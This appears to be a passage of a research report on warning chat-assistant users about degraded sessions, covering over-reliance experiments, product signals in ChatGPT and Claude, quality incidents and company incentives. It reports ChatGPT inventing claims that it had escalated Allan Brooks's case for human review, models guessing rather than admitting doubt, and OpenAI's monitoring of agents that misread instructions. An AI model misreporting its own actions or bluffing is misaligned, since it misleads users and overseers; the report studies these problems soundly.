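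| Clears when | A corrected formula passes the check, or the user marks the change as intended | The user confirms the list and the next two formulas pass | The user starts the new session, or the next five formulas pass |
| Limit on repetition | Once per fault, and again only if the user is about to act on the formula | Once every ten turns | Once per session |

In the bookkeeper's session, the first check fails at turn 9. The silent repair most likely works, and she sees only the grey line confirming that the application has kept the condition. If the repair fails, the level 1 notice appears, she clicks "Compare", and the missing `F:F, "<>disputed"` is easy to see next to the formula from turn 3. She asks for a correction and gets it.

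Suppose the condition disappears again at turn 11, when she asks for rounding, and another repair fails. The application now shows level 2, with a list of four requirements: one total per client, overdue invoices only, no disputed invoices, and amounts in euros. She confirms the list. If the formula at turn 12 is still wrong, the application moves to level 3 and suggests a new session without the faulty replies. The old session stays open for her to read.

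Following the threshold rule for false alarms, the later levels need more evidence because they take more of her time. Levels 2 and 3 stay on until several formulas have passed, so that one good reply doesn't switch them off. None of the notices is red or makes a sound. If she asks the assistant to send the reminders while a notice is open, the interlock holds them until she fixes the formula or chooses to send them anyway.

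Some situations need different rules. If the application loses the list, it should show "Requirements not checked". It should not suggest a new session to a user in distress.

A company could first log the notices without showing them to users, and tighten the triggers until at least half of the level 1 notices are correct. In the container experiment, students acted on two thirds of the alerts when half were correct and on almost none when 18% were correct. The company could then randomly assign users to all three levels, to level 1 alone or to no notices, and count the faulty formulas they use. If level 1 alone does as well as all three, as the result with the stricter two-state alarm suggests it might, the company should drop the other two.

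## Do people rely on an assistant more sensibly when it signals trouble?

Signals of doubt can make people accept fewer wrong answers from an assistant, but they often make people reject more correct ones too. The effects are mostly modest and vary with the signal and the task. Nearly all the experiments concern doubt about a single answer. There seems to be no experiment yet on whether warning users that a session has degraded improves their decisions.

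### A live display of the model's traits

The closest test is an MIT experiment, *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026). Its 246 participants chatted with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. The researchers used the model's activations to score it on six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), romantic tone, sophistication and roboticness.

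Each participant had two ten-minute chats, one with an ordinary assistant and one with the same model instructed to be bold and play any role the user proposed. The first chat had no display. In the second, 81 people again saw no display, 85 saw a static chart computed before the conversation began, and 80 saw a chart that changed every turn, along with a graph of each trait over time and a notice of the largest shift.

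After each chat, participants rated the model on six traits from −10 to +10. Karny and colleagues compared these ratings with the model's average scores over the conversation. They measured calibration error as the root mean square of the six gaps, with 1 equal to ten rating points. In the first chat the error was between 0.6 and 0.7, and participants' ratings after chatting were further from the model's scores than their predictions beforehand had been.

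In the second chat, people with either display had smaller errors than the control group (d = −0.36), and people with the changing display had smaller errors than those with the static one (d = −0.32). Cohen's d is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. A d of −0.36 means that a random person with a display would have a smaller error than a random person without one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if the displays had no effect. Most of the benefit came from the role-playing chats, where the model's traits varied more.

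Only the control group became more confident. On a seven-point scale, their belief that they could predict the model rose by 0.41 and their trust rose by 0.27. This is encouraging for those who worry that a display makes users overconfident, although the 0.41 rise was barely statistically significant (p = 0.046).

The experiment's main weakness is how it measured accuracy: a rating counted as accurate if it was close to the same internal scores that the display showed. Nobody checked whether the model's replies were correct or whether participants made better decisions. The final question asked for the "activation level" of each trait, which people with a display could have taken as a request to report what they had seen.

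Karny and colleagues reply that the display can't simply have given the answer away, because participants had to judge the whole conversation and so combine readings from many turns. One result supports this argument. If participants had just copied the last reading, their ratings should have been closer to the model's final scores with the changing display than with the static one, but there was no significant difference. Participants could still have got their answers from the display by averaging its readings, though, and one of the most accurate described comparing the percentages throughout the conversation.

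Another participant, P224, looked at the changing display and then ignored it, preferring to "know whether it was honest, toxic, etc. on my own". P224 had asked for advice on making friends, found the chatbot kind, and gave it the highest possible rating for empathy. The chatbot's empathy score was negative at every turn and averaged −0.38, so P224's rating counts as a large error in the experiment. But P224 may have judged the replies correctly, since they did read as supportive, as Karny and colleagues acknowledge, and each score is measured just before the model starts writing.

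The scores closely followed the trait level that the researchers' instructions were written to produce. This shows that the scores can detect an instruction to be cold, but not that a negative score during friendly advice means the advice is bad. None of the six trait scores would have revealed that the bookkeeper's formula had lost a condition.

### Answers that begin with "I'm not sure"

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested how hedged answers affect people's decisions. They asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. One group had no AI. The others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time, and they could also follow its links or search the web. For two of these groups, half the answers contained a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or in impersonal form ("There is uncertainty, but it seems...").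 The hedges appeared on both right and wrong answers.

People who saw first-person hedges got 72.8% of the questions right, compared with 63.9% for those who saw no hedges. Those who saw impersonal hedges got 67.9% right, which was not a significant improvement over no hedges. The group without AI did best, at 74.2%, because the AI was wrong so often. The table splits the results by whether the AI's answer was right.

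| Group and type of answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Control group, no hedges | 67.0% | 11.5% |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 56.4% | 7.8% |
| First-person group, hedged answers | 48.0% | 10.8% |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 67.2% | 5.2% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answers | 52.0% | 16.9% |

Both kinds of hedge reduced over-reliance by more than they increased the rejection of right answers, though this comparison comes from an exploratory analysis and is less certain than the overall scores. Participants were more likely to attribute a first-person hedge to the AI's own limits, and an impersonal one to conflicting information or a hard question. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system.

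People rely on an answer much less when the assistant hedges strongly. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% with "I am certain it's". A strong hedge could therefore stop nearly everyone from using a correct answer.

Hedges should work better if they match the model's real confidence. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024). Each of the 301 participants read a model's answers to 40 questions and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The models' internal confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations gave the right answer the higher estimate only 59% to 60% of the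 time, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The researchers then had the models write explanations that expressed low, medium or high confidence. To simulate an assistant that hedges accurately, they kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. People's ratings in this subset were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones.

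But in the multiple-choice tests, where participants also chose their own answers, those answers were no more accurate. Participants agreed with the model 82% of the time. On the questions where they overrode it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right 39% of the time. Knowing that an answer is doubtful helps only people who can act on it, and most participants lacked the knowledge to find a better one.

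### Confidence displays, disclaimers and friction

More detailed confidence information doesn't necessarily make people more careful. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, and half the answers were wrong. One group saw no confidence information. The other groups saw either a score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or highlighting on individual words.

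None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Word-level highlighting raised agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. People who saw it accepted about 57% of the wrong answers and rejected about 11% of the right ones, compared with 52% and 17% for people who saw no display. People who saw a score for the whole answer tended to make both errors more often, accepting 55% of the wrong answers and rejecting 23% of the right ones, though the score did not significantly change overall agreement.

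The step-by-step display left agreement unchanged but reduced checking. People followed links on 31.8% of questions instead of 55.7%, and searched the web on 24.7% instead of 34.2%. They seem to have relied on the display in place of outside evidence, which is risky because the model supplied the scores itself.

Warren and colleagues tested confidence labels, percentages and sources on a much larger sample of 5,151 American adults. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about gardening, physics or medicine. The type of indicator had very small effects on trust, with a confidence label earning slightly more than a percentage (d = 0.13). After people learned whether the answer was right, the indicator had no detectable effect on trust, while correctness had a very large one (d = 1.94). The experiment measured people's opinions of the answers but not what they would do with them,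 so it can't show whether anyone would have rejected a wrong answer or a right one.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways of making people more careful. The 400 participants answered two logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They answered each question alone, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o. One group got plain advice. The other groups got advice with a disclaimer asking them to verify it, with uncertain words highlighted, or with the final answer left out so that they had to work it out from the reasoning.

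The table covers cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer. For the jars, following the advice means moving more than halfway towards it.

| Form of advice | Logic: bad advice followed | Logic: good advice rejected | Jars: bad advice followed | Jars: good advice rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% | 61% | 20% |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 53% | 26% |
| Highlighted words | 38% | 48% | 58% | 20% |
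| Answer left out | 37% | 42% | 45% | 55% |

In the logic task, leaving out the answer and highlighting each made people follow less bad advice, but people also tended to reject more good advice. Only the disclaimer made them follow less bad advice and more good advice. Bo and colleagues divided the rate of following good advice by the rate of following bad advice, and the disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62.

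This is weaker evidence for disclaimers than it looks. The researchers made twelve comparisons with the ratio for plain advice, including separate ones for each of three definitions of following advice about the jars, and only this difference was significant (p = 0.04). Chance could easily produce one such result in twelve. None of the three methods significantly improved people's final answers.

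Other evidence on disclaimers is mixed. Bo and colleagues cite a classroom study in which a disclaimer reduced students' over-reliance, but ChatGPT's standard notice made no difference in Kıyak and colleagues' experiment. Bo and colleagues also expect a fixed disclaimer to lose its effect over time. Their participants saw it four times, but a regular user may see it every day.

Friction also requires more effort from people using the advice. Leaving out the answer nearly doubled the relative time people spent on advice about the jars, and many apparently decided the advice wasn't worth working out. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes the same trade-off in earlier research on cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they can accept advice.

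### When most answers are right

The assistant in Kim and colleagues' experiment was wrong so often that few people would keep using it. When an assistant makes fewer errors, the same hedges prevent fewer mistakes and lead users to doubt more correct answers.

A real detector would also hedge some correct answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) examined a rule for models that place pieces in a shared task, which adds a hedge whenever the model's uncertainty is above its median. The rule would catch 57% to 68% of wrong placements but also hedge 41% to 48% of correct ones. Signals for factual questions are better, with AUROC typically between 0.70 and 0.85 according to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), but they still make many mistakes.

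Suppose a detector adds hedges to 60% of wrong answers and 45% of right ones, and people respond as they did to Kim and colleagues' first-person hedges. For every 100 wrong answers hedged, people would accept 8.4 fewer, and for every 100 right answers hedged, they would reject 3 more. The table shows the result for 1,000 answers.

| Wrong answers | Hedges on wrong answers | Hedges on right answers | Wrong answers no longer accepted | Right answers newly rejected |
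|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 300 | 225 | 25 | 7 |
| 50 | 30 | 428 | 3 | 13 |

With 50 wrong answers, the hedges are worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does about five times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

### Does silence raise trust?

Automation bias is the tendency to go along with an automated system instead of looking for other evidence. It leads to errors of commission, such as pasting in a faulty formula because the assistant wrote it, and errors of omission, such as missing a fault because no warning appeared. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites research in which people followed AI advice over experts' recommendations and against clear evidence, leaving themselves and others worse off. A warning system should reduce errors of commission, but it could cause more errors of omission if users assume that an answer without a warning is correct.

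Kim and colleagues' results allow a rough check of whether the absence of a hedge raises trust. If it did, people who saw hedges on some answers should have accepted more of the unhedged wrong answers than the control group did. The group that saw impersonal hedges accepted 67.2% of them, compared with 67.0% in the control group, and the group that saw first-person hedges accepted only 56.4%. First-person hedges may have made people more careful with every answer. These figures come from separate statistical models, so small differences between them mean little.

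This is only partly reassuring. The hedges didn't depend on whether an answer was right, so answers without them were no more likely to be correct, and participants had only eight questions in which to start relying on unhedged answers. Even so, one participant wrote that when the AI seemed confident, "I assumed he was correct most of the time". People who used a more accurate warning system for months would have better reason to make that assumption.

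Villavicencio and colleagues' test of a step-by-step display provides some evidence for the worry, because people who had the display checked less. But the display was permanent, so the test doesn't show how people respond when a warning system gives no warning.

Telling users that a reply has no issues may be riskier than showing no label. The browser extension that Elangovan and colleagues tested flagged 43.9% of replies in the week when users could see its verdicts, and it put a green "No issues detected" label under nearly all the others. In a separate test on 100 conversations, it agreed with the researchers 75% of the time on whether there was any issue, so some of the green labels were probably wrong. However, the study had no control group and didn't measure whether users relied on the labels.

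Research on other automation is more worrying. In Dixon and colleagues' gauge experiment, students with a perfect alert apparently relied on its silence, which was sensible but would be dangerous with an alert that misses faults. Chat users might come to depend on silence in the same way, but that is an inference. The direct evidence on assistants comes from short sessions and doesn't show that silence increases over-reliance.

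### Who gains least?

People who already trust their own judgement may gain little from a warning. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), each extra point of confidence in their first answer, on a five-point scale, multiplied the odds that people would switch to the AI's answer by 0.58. At that rate, one more point would lower a 50% chance of switching to about 37%. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject good advice. Extra doubt about the assistant could lead them to reject more of it.

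Users who can't check an answer also gain little from a warning. One participant in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment reported verifying carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right. The bookkeeper is better able to check an answer because she knows her own requirements.

### The missing experiment

The missing experiment would give people real tasks in long sessions, use a detector that makes mistakes, and measure what people decide. Existing studies have only parts of this design. Karny and colleagues had a control group but no decisions to measure. Elangovan and colleagues followed people's own chats for two weeks, but chat logs don't show what users do afterwards.

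*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) offers a suitable way to measure reliance. The researchers put plausible false information into an assistant's replies in three kinds of task and measured how far it influenced participants' final submissions. Participants had a search engine beside the chat, so they could have checked the replies.

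Researchers could combine these methods by recruiting people who build spreadsheets for a living and planting some dropped conditions late in their sessions. One group would get no warnings, another would get warnings from a real detector, and a third would get the same number of warnings at random turns. Kim and colleagues' hedges improved accuracy even though they didn't indicate which answers were wrong, so some of the benefit of any warning may come from general caution, and the third group would show how much.

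The main outcomes would be the share of faulty formulas that people use, the share of good ones they discard, and the time they take. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* also recommends tracking follow-up questions and clicks on sources, which would show whether people check less when no warning appears.

The experiment is feasible. Suppose people use 50% of faulty replies without warnings and 40% with them. Researchers would need about 390 faulty replies per group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If 5% of turns are degraded, that requires 7,800 turns per group. Elangovan and colleagues' participants averaged 78 turns in the second week, so 100 such users per group could produce enough in a week. The study would actually need somewhat more turns, because replies to the same person aren't independent. The participants' conversations also averaged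 only about six turns, so researchers would have to find people whose work takes longer sessions.

Testing how the absence of a warning affects users would take more data, because only the faults the detector misses count. If it misses 40% of faults, detecting a change of the same size would take two and a half times as many turns as a test that could use every fault.

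## What do assistants tell users now?

ChatGPT and Claude mostly tell users how full the context window is, when a chat has reached its maximum length, or how long the user has been chatting. They rarely tell users that replies have become less reliable. The main exception is a system that stops some ChatGPT conversations when an agent may have misread its instructions.

### Capacity and time

The table shows the signals in ChatGPT, Claude and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

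| Signal | ChatGPT | Claude | Claude Code | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context meter | None listed | Coloured indicator in the desktop app | Countdown to compaction, and a breakdown on request | Share of the context window in use |
| Compaction notice | None listed | "Organizing its thoughts" | The countdown gives advance notice | Whether earlier turns are being summarised |
| Length limit | Notice that the chat has reached its maximum length | Error if a message would exceed the limit | Compaction usually prevents one | Amount of text |
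| Suggestion to start a new chat | In the length notice | In the length error | In Anthropic's advice to users | Amount of text |
| Break reminder | Pop-up during long sessions | Optional, after a daily time the user sets | None listed | Time |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* and the October entries in its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) mention neither a context meter nor a compaction notice. ChatGPT shows a notice about a chat's length only when the chat can't continue. A user in the forum thread *Issue with Conversation Duration Limit* quotes the notice as "You've reached the maximum length for this conversation", followed by a suggestion to start a new chat. Digital Today, a Korean news site, reports that OpenAI's official documents don't give the limit, so users can't predict when they will reach it.

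Claude's desktop app has an indicator that changes colour as the context window fills, according to the training company Codefinity. In Claude Code, a message counts down the context left before compaction, and the `/context` command shows what is using the space, according to *"Context Left Until Auto-Compact" in Claude Code* by Morph, which sells developer tools. Morph estimates that connections to five or more outside services can take up 30,000 to 50,000 tokens, so a high reading doesn't always mean a long session.

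Anthropic connects length with quality in its advice to users. *Anthropic Unveils Claude Code Session Tools for 1M Token Context* (Jengar, 2026) reports that the company published guidance in April 2026 on context rot and on when to continue, compact or abandon a Claude Code session. But the countdown shows only how much space is left.

Cursor, a coding editor, has used a length limit partly to protect quality. In the forum thread *conversation is too long*, a user asks why the editor keeps prompting them to start a new conversation. Someone apparently on Cursor's staff replies that the limit keeps the model from forgetting earlier messages or getting into a loop. The user could not have known this from the error message.

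ChatGPT and Claude both have break reminders, but neither reminder depends on the quality of the replies. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) introduced a pop-up that asks, "is this a good time for a break?" OpenAI said the aim was to help people control their time. Claude's reminder, described in Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours*, counts the user's total time with Claude that day, so it could appear in a chat that has just begun.

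### A warning about answer quality

The chat service Logicc warns users in two stages when a chat gets long. It first shows a friendly reminder to start a new chat soon. If the user carries on, it shows a second notice, with a warning symbol, that answer quality may now be affected. Logicc's help page explains why and advises users to summarise the relevant information at the start of the new chat.

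This warning is graded and includes a consequence and a remedy, which is more than the larger companies' length notices offer. But length still triggers it, so it has the same weaknesses as any session-length meter. The wording "may now be affected" is about as strong as the evidence supports, because a length count can't identify a particular fault.

### When ChatGPT stops an agent

OpenAI began using a more specific check in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, a model for complex, multi-step work. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), ChatGPT may pause or stop a conversation if the agent may have misinterpreted the user's instructions. The check covers accessing or transferring sensitive data and making destructive changes.

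OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* says that after a pause, users can open "Review findings", read an explanation, and compare it with what they asked for and what the agent did. They can then let the chat continue if that option is available. If they can't tell whether continuing is appropriate, OpenAI advises them to leave the task stopped.

This is close to what cockpit standards require, because the user learns what may be wrong and gets a clear next step. But in some cases, such as on mobile, ChatGPT ends the chat without a detailed explanation. The user can't resume the chat and can only review the agent's work themselves.

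The pause can also come too late, because the system reviews the agent's reasoning and actions asynchronously, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring*. An action may already have finished before the system flags it, and stopping the conversation doesn't undo it. OpenAI also warns that the system can miss problems and flag legitimate work, but gives no figures for either. It tells developers to keep requiring human approval for consequential actions.

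The check wouldn't help the bookkeeper while she was only asking for formulas. If she had an agent send the reminders, the system might treat that as a transfer of sensitive data, but it would still have to detect that some recipients had disputed invoices.

### Summaries and instructions the user may not see

Compaction changes the model's input, but the old messages usually stay on the screen. A user can scroll up, find a requirement in its original words, and reasonably assume that the model still has those words.

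Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* says that users on paid plans with code execution enabled "may occasionally notice" Claude "organizing its thoughts" when a summary replaces part of the conversation. The phrase suggests that Claude is thinking harder, and someone who hasn't read the help page is unlikely to guess what happened. The notice also doesn't show what the summary left out. But Anthropic keeps the full chat history so that Claude can refer back to it, which should make some losses recoverable.

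Smaller products show users more. Dartmouth's *Chat Compaction* describes a university chat tool that can grey out the messages a summary has replaced. TypingMind's *Context Summary* describes a similar feature, which checks whether to summarise when the chat fills about 70% of the context window. Users can choose to see a checkpoint in the chat. With either design, the bookkeeper could see that the model no longer had her third message word for word, and restate it if it mattered.

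Google's coding editor Antigravity may hide truncation from users. In *Truncating warnings*, a post on Google's developer forum, Tommy_Medal describes asking the editor's Gemini model to warn of truncation and never getting a warning. The model's explanation was that the system replaces old text with a summary and instructs the model not to mention it. That explanation is the only evidence for the instruction, and the model could have made it up. The forum reply didn't confirm it and suggested reporting a bug.

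Companies can also add instructions to a long chat. Some Claude users found a "long conversation reminder" in the log of the model's reasoning. Fitzgerald's *The Long Conversation Problem* says the reminder told Claude to skip flattery, evaluate the user's ideas critically, and avoid reinforcing beliefs that might be symptoms of mania or psychosis. Fitzgerald quotes a user whose long conversations all turned into arguments about the reminder.

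Fitzgerald concludes that such instructions should be invisible, because seeing them makes people feel watched. But hiding them would leave users to guess why a friendly assistant had suddenly become critical. The reminder may even have made Claude more reliable, since agreeing too readily is itself a fault. Users needed a short explanation addressed to them, but instead they came across the model's instructions.

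### Switching to a weaker model

A session can also get worse because a different model takes over. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, safety checks sent some requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, with a notice to the user. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Fable 5 also passed requests about developing advanced AI models to a less capable model, but without notice.

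The system card, Anthropic's safety document for the model, gives a different account. According to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Fable 5 "will not fall back to a different model", and the safeguards instead limit its effectiveness. Users would then get a deliberately weaker answer from the model they had chosen, and might well blame their own prompts. Anthropic disclosed this in a 319-page document that few users would read.

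Anthropic changed its approach the day after the release, following protests from AI researchers. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez. The company promised that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 and that developers would get a reason for each refusal.

As of late 2026, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes a notice that appears when the model switches and a label on the reply naming the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back. Claude may switch again if the flagged request is still in the conversation, so Anthropic suggests editing that message. A file or search result that the user didn't write can also trigger a switch. Users who would rather decide each time can turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged message pauses the chat.

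One flagged message can therefore lower the quality of a whole session, even though the same later questions would go to the stronger model in a new chat. This fits the definition of within-session degradation, and the user learns exactly what has changed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that users of Anthropic's own apps will get the same notice for all switches from Opus 5 and 5.5. In products that other companies build on Claude, the developer has to set up any switching and decide what to tell users.

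ChatGPT's rules are less clear. When users on the $200 Pro plan reach their weekly GPT-6 Pro limit, ChatGPT automatically switches them to GPT-5.6 Thinking at medium effort. OpenAI's help page says ChatGPT shows when the allowance resets if that information is available, but it doesn't mention telling users about the switch. ChatGPT has also moved emotionally or legally sensitive conversations to a more cautious model. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that many paying users objected to losing the model they had picked.

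### How users learned of Anthropic's faults

Sometimes the company behind an assistant doesn't know that its quality has fallen. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs made some of Claude's replies worse. Users complained, but the problem looked at first like normal variation, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

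Anthropic informed users through its status page. The incident report, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), shows how the news came out:

- On 9 September, Anthropic announced that it had fixed two bugs. One had affected a small percentage of Claude Sonnet 4 requests from 5 August to 4 September, and had got worse from 29 August. The other had affected some Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4 requests from 26 August to 5 September.
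- On 12 September, it added that the second bug had also affected Opus 3, and that it had found the root causes of the reported problems.
- On 17 September, it published a technical explanation.

Users therefore learned the dates of the first bug five weeks after it began and several days after the fix. Even then, they couldn't tell from the status page whether their own replies were among the small percentage affected. Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it find the bugs. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic also denied ever reducing quality because of "demand, time of day, or server load".

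A similar problem arose in spring 2026 from three changes to Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the first, on 4 March, lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to make replies faster. Anthropic announced this in the product. After users complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent, Anthropic added startup notices and a control for changing the setting, but most people stayed on medium. Anthropic restored a higher default on 7 April. As with Chrome's security warning, the design of the choice seems to have influenced users more than the information they were given.

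The second change made individual sessions worse. From 26 March, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once if a session had been idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every later turn. The model continued working while losing more and more of its record of why it had made earlier choices, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. Starting a new session would have cleared the fault, but Anthropic's account doesn't mention telling affected users. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and Anthropic took over a week to find the cause. It released a fix on 10 April.

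The third change, on 16 April, was an instruction to the model to keep its text short. Anthropic's tests before release had found no harm, but broader tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and the company removed the instruction on 20 April.

Anthropic again credited users' reports with exposing the problems. It rejected the charge that it had not been open, telling Fortune (2026) that it had documented the causes in full. The explanation was detailed, but it came after the fixes, too late to help anyone deciding in March whether to trust a reply. No warning system could have told users about causes that Anthropic hadn't found, but checking the replies might have caught some of the effects.

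### What ChatGPT told Allan Brooks

In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded a man named Allan Brooks that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the fate of the world depended on him. The delusion lasted nearly a month. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, analysed the transcripts, which run to over a million words, in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (2025). He found that OpenAI's safety tools repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages to Brooks.

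This suggests that OpenAI could have detected the trouble with tools it already had. It doesn't prove that OpenAI was running them on the conversation at the time, or that anyone at the company saw a flag and ignored it.

When Brooks realised what had happened, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it was escalating the conversation for internal review. When Brooks asked whether this was true, ChatGPT assured him that his distress had automatically triggered a moderation flag and that it had manually triggered another. A few hours later, it told him that the conversation was marked for human review as a "high-severity incident".

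ChatGPT had made all this up. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't start a human review and can't see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which replied with instructions for changing what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered. After he protested, he got a general message about hallucinations and advice to give bad replies a thumbs-down.

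Adler recommends giving a chatbot an up-to-date list of its features and regularly testing whether it describes them honestly. An assistant with reliability warnings would need the same list and tests, because a worried user is likely to ask it whether anything has gone wrong. The application should answer that question from its records of warnings and failed checks.

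## Do AI companies have reasons to show such warnings?

AI companies have commercial and legal reasons both to show reliability warnings and to avoid them. The main chatbot laws in California, New York and the European Union let companies decide whether to show them. Most of the companies' motives are inferred from how the business works. There seems to be no public record of a company rejecting a warning for fear of losing users, or adopting one to save money.

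### Would warnings drive users away?

If two assistants make the same mistakes and only one points them out, the one that does may look worse. A bookkeeper would notice three warnings in an afternoon, but she might never learn about three mistakes that a rival assistant didn't mention. This is a plausible reason for a company not to show warnings, though nobody seems to have published data on whether such warnings make users leave.

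There is better evidence that people dislike going without an answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, showed 599 people a series of 18 replies that included true answers, made-up answers and, for most groups, refusals. Participants were most satisfied with the true answers. They rated the made-up answers as less accurate, but were still more satisfied with them than with refusals.

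Explaining refusals raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 when they were rare, but the increase was not significant when they were frequent. Even when refusals were rare and explained, average satisfaction across all 18 replies was slightly lower than with an assistant that never refused (3.21 compared with 3.38).

However, the groups' overall ratings of the assistant didn't differ significantly, although people with a strong need for definite answers preferred the assistant that never refused. People can find a refusal annoying without thinking worse of the product, which weakens the argument that they would switch to a rival. A warning should also annoy people less than a refusal does, because the bookkeeper would still get her formula.

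Participants rated the assistant's answers as no more accurate when it sometimes refused than when it never did. A company therefore can't count on warnings to make users trust its other replies more. This is disappointing commercially, but reassuring for anyone who worries that users will put too much trust in replies without warnings.

All eight chatbot users whom Warren and colleagues interviewed thought it was important to know how confident a chatbot was. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) also cites a study in which well-judged expressions of uncertainty led to more trust and satisfaction than overconfidence did.

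Badly judged warnings may lead users to reject correct suggestions. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration*, people accepted 87% of correct moves when the model didn't hedge and 49% when it wrongly did. Only 13 correct moves had a mistaken hedge, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But a company with a poor detector has a good commercial reason not to show its warnings, and its users are probably better off without them too.

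Companies may also worry that warnings will reduce engagement, since suggesting a new session gives the user a convenient moment to stop. State attorneys general are investigating how OpenAI handles user engagement, according to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI's impact on children and vulnerable users*. OpenAI already interrupts long sessions with break reminders, so it seems willing to lose some usage.

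### Benchmarks that reward guessing

Companies compete on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and most benchmarks penalise a model for admitting doubt. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" attributes models' tendency to guess when uncertain partly to grading. A typical benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" always scores zero. Of ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

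Suppose two models take a test of 100 questions. The first answers 80, gets 75 right, and says it doesn't know the other 20. The second does equally well on those 80 but guesses on the other 20 and gets 5 of them right. The second model wins by 80 points to 75, although it gave 20 wrong answers and the first gave only 5.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, *t*, in the instructions. A correct answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns none, but a wrong answer loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points. If a model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is

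*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t* ÷ (1 − *t*),

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 50%, each mistake loses one point, and the first model now wins by 70 points to 60. With a target of 90%, each mistake loses nine points. This is the same one-to-nine ratio as in the bookkeeper's case, where a warning was worthwhile once the chance of a fault passed 10%.

Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, so this incentive is well documented from inside a leading company. Some of the pressure comes from ordinary users and raters, so the incentive doesn't show that companies deliberately train models to bluff. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites earlier work showing that the people who rate answers for training often prefer confident, fluent ones, and a model trained on those ratings learns to sound confident.

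Better grading would mostly affect the model's replies. A benchmark grades the reply, so a company could add a separate detector and a notice in the application without losing any points. But it wouldn't gain any either, and a detector can't rely much on confidence scores from a model that tends to guess.

### Savings and business customers

One long session takes more computing than several short ones with the same total number of turns, because the application resends the whole conversation at every turn. If each turn adds 500 tokens, a session of 100 turns makes the model process 500 × (1 + 2 + ... + 100), or about 2.5 million tokens. Ten sessions of ten turns would need 275,000, about a ninth as many. Companies can reduce the difference in cost by storing and reusing much of the earlier computation.

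This gives a company some reason to encourage new sessions, at least for users who pay a fixed monthly price. Developers usually pay by the token, so their long sessions also bring in more money. Compaction can also shorten the input without a warning to the user. Cost is a bad basis for a reliability warning too, because a company could be tempted to tell users that quality has fallen just to save computing.

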